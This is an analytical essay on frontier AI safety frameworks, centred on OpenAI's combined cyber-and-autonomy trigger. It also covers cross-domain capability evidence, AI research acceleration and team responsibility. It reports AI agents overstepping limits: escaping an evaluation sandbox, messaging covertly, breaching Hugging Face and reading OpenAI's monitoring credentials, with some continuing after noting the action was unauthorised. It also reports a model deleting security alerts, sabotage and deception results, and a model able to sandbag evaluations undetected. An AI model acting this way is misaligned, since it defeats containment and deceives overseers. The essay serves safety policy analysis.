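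Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, disputed that the text was ambiguous. He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its plan or updated it before the release, instead of blaming the wording. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them beforehand. It also said OpenAI couldn't prove that the model lacked the necessary autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

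OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well an agent completes tasks through the command line.

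California's attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over the release seems to have followed, so no official has said which reading of the framework is correct.

The weakest part of OpenAI's defence is that it treated the two halves of the rule differently. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cyber skill, but it treated the model as High because it "cannot rule out the possibility". For autonomy, which it was worse at measuring, OpenAI said it did not yet have evidence that the model had the ability, and treated the ability as absent. If it had used the cautious standard for both, the weakness of its tests would have been a reason to apply the safeguards.

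### What the tests showed about the model's autonomy

OpenAI considers a model for the High cyber rating only if it does well on three kinds of test: professional hacking competitions, consistent exploitation of known kinds of flaws in web applications, and start-to-finish attacks on imitation computer networks called "cyber ranges". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet all three thresholds. It was no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the competitions and only slightly better on the web applications (90% against 87%).

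GPT-5.3-Codex improved most on the cyber ranges, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the result shows what the model could do but not how reliably it could do it. The simulated networks also had no active defenders and fewer distractions than a real network.

Cyber range results are also evidence about autonomy, because the attacks involve many steps. In one scenario, the model had to control a machine over an unreliable connection, which took sustained coordination and much trial and error. OpenAI had not seen an earlier model do this reliably. It concluded that results across the scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing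 new results after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process.

Other results support OpenAI's judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short. The outside security company Irregular tested it on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints and to recover when something goes wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges. In Irregular's testing, it also often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, and the testers had to restart it, so it did not convincingly show long-range autonomy.

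The model could clearly work for a long time, but it probably couldn't carry out a complicated attack on a realistic target without help. "We cannot rule it out" would have been a fair summary of this evidence, and OpenAI had treated that as enough on the cyber side.

The system card also gives a small example of what such a model might do if it were misaligned. In one cyber range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that the testers had left exposed by mistake and used it to delete the alerts. This interfered with monitoring, but it wasn't misalignment, because evading the defences was part of the model's assigned task.

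Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model averaged 0.88 out of 1 on tasks involving sabotage of AI research, counting the best of ten attempts on each. GPT-5.2-Codex had scored 0.66, and the new model also did better than human experts. Apollo warned that gains like this may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to do harm. The tests were short and told the model to commit sabotage, so they show how well it can do so when instructed, but not whether it could avoid detection in real research. Apollo also found low but non-zero rates of covert deception.

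OpenAI was monitoring internal use of its coding agents, and took the results as a sign that the model had little tendency towards misalignment. But it reviewed the activity only afterwards, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. If OpenAI had concluded that the model had long-range autonomy, it would have needed better monitoring. That gave it an incentive to conclude otherwise, which is a reason to have someone else check, even though it doesn't show that the incentive affected the conclusion.

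### The cost of requiring two positive tests

The argument for a combined trigger is based on what a model needs to cause harm, but the rule has to rely on test results, and every test misses some of the models it should catch. A developer can therefore be right that escape requires both cyber skill and autonomy and still choose a bad rule.

Suppose the cyber test misses 10% of models that are dangerous in that respect and the autonomy test misses 40%. These numbers are invented, but the second is higher because OpenAI had only substitutes for an autonomy test. If the errors are independent, the chance that both tests catch a model with both abilities is:

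0.9 × 0.6 = 54%

Out of 100 models with the dangerous combination of cyber skill and autonomy, 46 would go without the extra safeguards under the combined rule, compared with 10 if cyber skill alone triggered them.

This result doesn't depend much on the errors being independent. The pair can catch at most 60%, the same as the weaker test alone. It would reach that rate if the tests missed the same models as often as possible, which might happen if the models underperformed on both. If the tests missed different models as often as possible, the pair would catch 50%.

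But the rule also has a benefit. Suppose a developer builds 100 models with dangerous cyber skill. Half are also dangerously autonomous, and the autonomy test wrongly flags 20% of the other half.

| Rule | Models with both abilities that get the safeguards | Models without dangerous autonomy that get them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber test alone | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Both tests | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

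The combined rule avoids unnecessary safeguards on 36 models but leaves 18 additional dangerous models without safeguards. The rule is worth using only if leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is, on average, less than twice as bad as applying safeguards to a model unnecessarily.

The harms from an unnecessary safeguard and a missing one are unlikely to be that close. An unnecessary safeguard might use a fifth more computing power and annoy some researchers, while a missing one could, in OpenAI's own description of the risk, compromise the company's ability to deal with every other risk. Most models with both abilities may never try to escape, which reduces the average harm from a missing safeguard, but the chance of an attempt would have to be very small before the two harms were comparable.

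A developer could keep the combined trigger and miss fewer dangerous models by requiring a model to be clearly below the autonomy threshold before exempting it from the safeguards. If this stricter standard cut the autonomy test's misses from 40% to 10%, the two tests together would catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of dangerous models. More harmless models would also get safeguards, which would make the rule less appealing. The combined trigger becomes more attractive as autonomy tests improve, but a developer needs good tests before relying on it.

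### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an incident made the danger in OpenAI's risk column much less hypothetical. It began with training runs that OpenAI had started in the spring. Many of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some faced tasks that they couldn't complete with the tools they had, and in May they began leaving messages for each other in an internal software service that many runs shared. By late May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed both behaviours.

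Sabin (2026) reported other warnings in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to agents in an evaluation but decided not to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been using and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet and had a new way to exchange messages.

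The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test that requires a model to find and exploit flaws in software. Agents that were stuck began looking for the answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. Between 10 and 13 July, they got into the company's systems using previously unknown flaws and login details that were already exposed online. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own network. According to Sabin, they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring.

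Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models only on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity inside its network.

Two models took part, both running with reduced safeguards. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it.

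Cyber skill let the agents get through the barriers, but persistence made them much more likely to try. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason for longer. Training had probably contributed, because agents had sometimes earned rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their training environments.

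According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but went on anyway, while others declined to take part. OpenAI described the agents' main aim as cheating on a test, so the incident shows that a model can defeat a developer's containment without a long-term plan to escape human control.

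### Whether the rule would have helped

The incident supports the threat model behind the combined trigger. Models with strong cyber skill kept working for days, got out of their sandbox and reached part of the system meant to watch for intruders. OpenAI had described this combination fifteen months earlier.

It also revived the argument from February. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who recalled that OpenAI had excused GPT-5.3-Codex because it supposedly lacked autonomy. Johnston said the model behind the breach plainly had that ability, and he asked what had happened to the safeguards. OpenAI already rated Sol as High in cyber skill, and even on its own reading of the framework, a High model with that much autonomy needs protections against misalignment.

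On either reading, the safeguard column requires those protections for "large-scale internal deployment". The agents were taking part in an evaluation, and only a small number of staff used the research model, so OpenAI could argue that the requirement didn't apply. Before the incident, the company monitored most internal use of its coding agents and many of its main training runs, but not the evaluations in which the breach happened. So even if the Midas Project had won the argument in February, the safeguards might still have been missing in July.

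The breach happened during a test of how dangerous the models were, which is a problem for any rule based on test results. A developer that waits for the results of a cyber test and an autonomy test before adding protections has none in place during the tests. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off refusals, since a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. But OpenAI could have kept monitoring on, because monitoring that doesn't intervene doesn't lower the score.

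Constantin reported that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said monitoring wasn't running on the research model because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. This is the kind of error in the 54% calculation, though here it came from a judgement made before testing was complete. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from the incident, so they might do less well on an unfamiliar one.

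Autonomy is also harder to measure when agents work together. The agents shared discoveries and login details, so one could continue where another had stopped. A test of how long a single agent can work alone would not capture this, because each agent might fall below an autonomy threshold while the group kept an attack going for days.

The incident doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the models in July were newer and more capable, and one had specific training in persistence. The independent evidence is also incomplete. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to review the agents' behaviour, but only for events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the training in May and June, when agents first used the message board,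 and the early warnings that OpenAI didn't act on.

### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI immediately stopped the evaluation, shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It then spent August changing the rules for training and testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company presented the changes as part of a broader tightening and not simply as a reaction to the breach.

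The pause in training lasted two weeks, but the new monitoring moved away from the combined trigger of dangerous cyber skill and long-range autonomy. It depends on a model's general capability, so nobody has to establish first that the model has both. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work.

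Fast agents can do a lot in an hour, but an hour is much better than the weeks in which staff didn't see why the first message board mattered. OpenAI said in its technical report that it was also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

This rule takes more resources to follow than a combined trigger and is broader, since it covers a model that is good at mathematics and poor at hacking, as long as the model is as capable overall as Sol and uses tools. But a developer can apply it from the start of a test, and it still applies if the developer misjudges one particular ability. Keeping cyber skill as a trigger for the strictest isolation still seems sensible, because the value of a stronger sandbox depends on how good the model is at escaping.

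### Astra and the Critical threshold

After the breach, several AI safety experts thought that the models responsible had already reached the Critical level for cyber skill, at which OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development. Calvin said the internal model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. Johnston agreed, based on a plain reading of the criteria, but noted that the model might not meet one definition. That definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the flaws in this incident were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

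The first model OpenAI rated as Critical was Astra, which had no part in the incident. While that rating was only a possibility, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026). This time OpenAI treated its uncertainty as a reason for safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse.

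OpenAI based its formal rating in September partly on benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra also did far better than Sol on these, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. These results and the experts' tests on a hardened browser and operating system convinced OpenAI that Astra met the threshold.

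OpenAI's protections against unauthorised actions by Astra covered internal development as well as release, so the gap around "large-scale internal deployment" no longer mattered for this model. OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. For models at High, though, the February interpretation still rested on OpenAI's stated intention, and the treatment of a model just below Critical could still depend on the judgement about its autonomy.

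Lawmakers and investigators reacted to the breach more visibly than California had to the dispute over wording. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. The Center for AI Safety reported that two members of Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require covered developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their AI systems. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European law might not apply to the research model. The framework OpenAI wrote for European and Californian rules covers models it has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that result from "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

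OpenAI's tests of Astra also gave developers a new reason to be careful about exempting a model from safeguards because of a low test score. OpenAI found that Astra was better aligned than Sol, but also better at controlling its written reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra did this unprompted. If a later model did, it could fail an autonomy test on purpose, and under a combined trigger that result alone would remove the safeguards against misalignment.

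## What measurements show about effects across domains

Part of the dispute depends on measurable facts. If cyber skill and autonomy always rose together with general ability, a developer could track both with one overall score, and separate tests would add little. If autonomy made no difference to what a model could do in biology, the team assessing biological risks could safely ignore it. Research automation would hardly need a threshold if it made programmers faster without leading to dangerous models sooner. The evidence on these points is uneven, and much of it comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

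### Do the capabilities move separately from general ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that one general underlying dimension explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores across standard benchmarks. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI did a similar analysis of newer tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and also found a dominant general dimension. The next dimension separated models that were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at mathematics and vision from models with the opposite profile. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at the agentic end.

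Autonomy seems to be partly separable from general ability. But samples like these mix models of different ages and sizes, which makes any two skills look closely related, because almost every skill improves from one generation to the next. A developer deciding about one new model cares more about the variation that this shared improvement doesn't explain, because that is where a surprise would show up.

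Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

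Epoch AI compared the model with the earlier trend in cyber skill, so its result doesn't show that cyber skill had outpaced general ability. A model that was ahead in everything would also be ahead in hacking. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought that Mythos was not a break in the trend after allowing for its larger size and the time that had passed, but that it had still crossed a threshold at which its cyber skill became "quite scary". A developer needs to know when a model crosses such a threshold, even if it got there through ordinary general progress.

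Epoch AI also found that "cyber skill" may be too coarse a category. Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting known flaws, but its advantage in finding flaws was harder to establish. Twenty-one notable organisations reported 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to secure software, so the increase may partly reflect spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainer saw no evidence that the model beat earlier tools.

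Some of the improvement may have been in autonomy rather than hacking skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on single hacking puzzles and on simulated attacks with many steps. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the puzzles and "significant improvement" on the simulations. Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5, on CyScenarioBench, the multi-stage test on which GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing. A developer can't tell from a test like this whether the model got better at hacking or only at keeping track of a long task.

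Researchers have also estimated how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed models in cyber skill and in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the cyber lag as of October 2026, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates it from AISI's own tests. For general ability, Epoch AI gives an average lag, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, gives a December calculation.

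| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber evaluations of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General index of many benchmarks | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall benchmark scores from the tester Artificial Analysis, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

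Comparing the first row with the last would exaggerate the difference, since Raschka used a later date and another organisation's scores. Epoch AI's two figures are the fairest comparison, and they differ by two or three months. Even that difference could depend on the choice of tests, because AISI's range starts at four months, the same as the general lag. If the difference is real, general ability and hacking skill can improve at different rates, perhaps because developers of open models concentrated on general benchmarks or closed developers trained harder on hacking.

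A lag also doesn't show whether the trailing model is dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

A high general score can overstate how well a model works autonomously. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that score highest on its general index.

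These results slightly favour separate tests for cyber skill and autonomy, but they don't show whether each test needs its own threshold. A developer could learn more by predicting each new model's cyber and autonomy results from its general score alone, before running the specialised tests. The specialised tests are worth having if these predictions regularly put models on the wrong side of a threshold, even if the overall correlation is strong. If that almost never happens, the developer could do much less specialised testing.

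### Do autonomy and cyber skill raise success in other domains?

Two experiments published in early 2026 measured how much language models help novices in biology, and their results seem quite different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, tested novices on problems they solved on a computer. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

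Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. Of the participants with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. If one or two steps stop nearly everyone, help with the other steps hardly changes how many people complete the whole sequence.

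Neither experiment isolates the effect of autonomy, because neither compared a chat assistant with an agent built on the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which hints that taking the person out of the process might raise success. But that result comes from computer tasks, in which the model doesn't need a person to do physical work.

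*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with access to 18 tools against plain GPT-4 on ordinary chemistry problems. Expert chemists preferred the answers from the version with tools. When GPT-4 did the grading, it tended to rate the plain version's answers higher, apparently because they were fluent, so automated grading of such tests may be unreliable. The experiment shows that tools help, but a model with tools may still need human supervision.

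In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed more than 36,000 reactions over several rounds and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials. The project makes it more plausible that an agent could work without a skilled experimenter, but it had no comparison group in which a human scientist used a chatbot.

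For cyberattacks, most of the evidence comes from real cases. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a handful of decision points in each campaign. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up login details, so the operators had to check its output.

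The campaign is good evidence that autonomy replaces skilled labour in cyberattacks, so the same number of people can attempt more of them. It isn't evidence that each attempt became more likely to succeed, because nobody knows how well the same group would have done by hand. The account also comes from the company that sells the model. Attacks of this kind have changed how experts write about the risk. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report* treated it as largely hypothetical in 2025 and described real incidents in 2026.

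Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described a case in which intrusion served another crime, extortion. A criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The model helped with the intrusions and analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand.

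This fits the multiplier view fairly well, since the break-in was only a means of extorting the victims. But most frameworks would count the whole episode under cyberattacks, so it hardly tests whether cyber skill raises risk in a domain with its own team and threshold. The Hugging Face incident is a better test, because the agents' hacking also put OpenAI's security monitoring at risk. None of these cases involved a biological or chemical weapon.

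The evidence supports treating autonomy as a multiplier of cyber risk. For biology, the size of the effect is unknown and could be close to zero. Researchers could measure it by giving novices the same model as either a chat assistant or an agent, each with or without the ability to break into a mock server that holds harmless information they need. If autonomy and cyber skill multiply each other, novices whose model has both should do better than the separate effects would predict.

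That experiment would need about 1,700 people, more than ten times as many as the laboratory trial. Each of its four groups would need about 430 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%. Researchers would probably have to score individual steps instead and combine the results, which would again require them to account for how the steps depend on each other.

### Does research automation bring thresholds closer together?

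Finishing an experiment in half the time does not necessarily halve the time until the next dangerous model, so evidence about research tasks has to be kept separate from evidence about how quickly a company's models improve.

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of tasks. The organisation records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, roughly of this form:

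chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about seven hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR had originally reported a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. The difference alone doesn't establish that automated research sped up progress.

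The timing doesn't fit very well, though. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the doubling time was already down to 89 days for models released since 2024. AI was leading very little research then. Epoch AI found a speed-up in three of four measures of capability and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models. METR has changed its tasks since January, so 89 days and 3.6 months aren't directly comparable, but the horizons don't show an obvious further acceleration during 2026.

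The horizons are also uncertain. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This uncertainty is a problem for a developer setting a threshold at a particular number of hours.

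Each doubling of a model's time horizon doesn't represent an equal step in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one fairly easily, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, was much harder.

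Real research is messier than METR's checkable tasks. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI has measured in its own work and 41 times Google's. Naam is criticising estimates that other people derived from METR's results, so the ratios don't mean that METR mismeasured its own tasks. But they suggest that a 27-hour horizon doesn't justify leaving an AI unsupervised on a research project for 27 hours.

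Judgement may explain part of the difference, but the evidence conflicts. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model did much better in Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026), which tests how well a model or a person chooses experiments. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill couldn't decide the outcome. On eight open-ended research tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 experts. Perhaps models do well when an experiment gives them feedback and badly when they have to decide what is worth measuring.

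Anthropic estimated that its models led 26% of its research, under human supervision, in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from its own models. The share doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If that 26% stopped taking up any human time and everything else stayed the same, the company would finish the same work at most 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be much larger if the models took over work that was holding everyone else up.

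Staff estimates of how much faster they work can be unreliable. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers take 19% longer, although they believed they had worked faster. METR (2026) thinks the tools were probably speeding people up by early 2026, but considers its newer data very weak evidence of how much.

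### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The most direct evidence on overall progress comes from a team that METR sent to Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team examined internal test results, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the team's main result, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on the company's internal capabilities index since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

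Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's team guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

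Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that public models also show less acceleration than the internal ones. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

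If progress really has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more, because progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates the speedup by assuming that compute keeps growing as before. If compute and methods each contributed half of the old growth, better methods must arrive three times as fast to double the total. If compute contributed only a third, they must arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

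Finding better methods, in turn, takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each:

rate of discovery ∝ √labour × √experimental compute

A company needs nine times as much effective labour to triple discovery without more compute. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of about 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. By the same equation, using compute 2.3 times as efficiently, as in *TasteVal*, would increase discovery by about half even with no extra labour. That assumes the result carries over from eight test tasks to a whole company, which nobody has shown.

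The important question for the dispute about categories is whether faster overall progress also speeds up dangerous abilities. If models would have taken a year to go from one biology threshold to the next, doubling the pace would cut that to six months, but only if biological ability follows the index. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and the acceleration Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Cyber skill probably benefits, since it depends heavily on programming, but models' advice on laboratory work might not improve nearly as fast.

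The only observed interval is in cyber skill, where OpenAI's models went from High in February 2026 to Critical in September, a little under seven months. That was fast, but nobody knows how long it would have taken without AI doing some of the research.

Anthropic's threshold can be met before this question is answered. Under its July 2026 policy, as Cotra summarises it, a model meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The published numbers are close to the threshold. If AI causes 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone brings the pace to about 1.7, so whether the threshold has been met depends on whether the policy requires AI to account for the whole doubling or just most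 of it.

All this favours measuring research automation across the whole company, since a biology or cyber team would not have found the acceleration, but it doesn't yet show that the effect extends to biology. A developer could test that by randomly assigning comparable research projects to its newest internal model or to one from a year earlier, with the same staff time and computing power. After several months, it would apply each group's discoveries to otherwise identical training runs and compare the resulting models on biology, cyber and programming tests. The main difficulty might be finding researchers willing to work with the older model, since some programmers in METR's later study didn't want to do their tasks without AI.

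## Who is responsible for a capability that affects every domain

METR's team found the acceleration at Anthropic because its job was to look at the whole company. Inside a company, it often isn't clear who has that job. How the developer classifies a capability can affect whether anyone tests it, because people tend to test what their own category covers and assume that someone else is testing the rest.

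A hypothetical model illustrates the problem. It scores 47 points on a biology test with a threshold of 50, is rated High in cyber skill, and can work unattended for three days. The company wants to sell access to the model and let its own engineers use it.

Although the score of 47 is below the threshold of 50, there is roughly a 27% chance that the model's true ability is above it, if the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points and the team has no other evidence. This estimate doesn't account for what the model could do with three days and a way into other people's computers.

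### One team for each category

If the company uses separate categories, the biology team runs its usual test, finds the model below the threshold and has no grounds to delay the release. The cyber team rates the model High, so its lead can hold the release until the safeguards against hacking are good enough. If autonomy is also a category, a third team records the three days and takes whatever steps that result requires, perhaps closer monitoring of long runs.

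All three teams have done their jobs, but none has checked whether long runs and hacking make the model more dangerous in biology. The cyber safeguards happen to help, since a model that refuses to break into servers can't steal unpublished research for a would-be attacker. But developers relax those safeguards for security professionals. OpenAI, for instance, planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and later to more defenders, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In the invented case, the cyber team would check whether it could trust such customers with hacking tools, then give them a model that can hack for three days. That model would have no biology safeguards, because the biology team never had to build any.

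A lower warning level would catch some models that fall just short of a main threshold. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "tracked capability levels" below its main thresholds, including one for CBRN help that could lead to significant but not severe harm. If the invented model reached a level like that, the biology team would have to assess the risk and add proportionate safeguards. But DeepMind accepts a model that reaches no level, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to a serious risk. That reasoning applies to each category separately, and it is weakest for a model that comes close to a level in several categories.

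### Every domain team tests the combination

When a framework treats capabilities such as autonomy and cyber skill as multipliers, each domain team tests the model with those capabilities at full strength. Suppose the biology team lets the model work as an agent for three days and gives it a mock server to break into, and its score rises to 55. The biology lead can then block the release until the model has biology safeguards, which is the right outcome.

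Getting there takes a lot of skill unrelated to biology. The team needs a good agent harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory and keeps it on task. If the team borrows an old harness that stops after four hours, the model might score 48 and pass. The biologists may not notice the mistake, because they have no independent figure for how long the model can work.

The team also can't learn what to fix from one test at full strength. To decide whether to limit the length of runs or block the hacking, it would need four versions of the test, one for each combination of the two abilities. Each further enabling capability would double the number of versions.

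Nobody is responsible for the three-day estimate, either. The biology team might estimate three days and the cyber team five, because they use different tasks, and neither has much reason to resolve the difference. A loss-of-control team could settle on one figure, but the company would then have more or less made that team responsible for autonomy without calling it that.

### A reviewer who combines the findings

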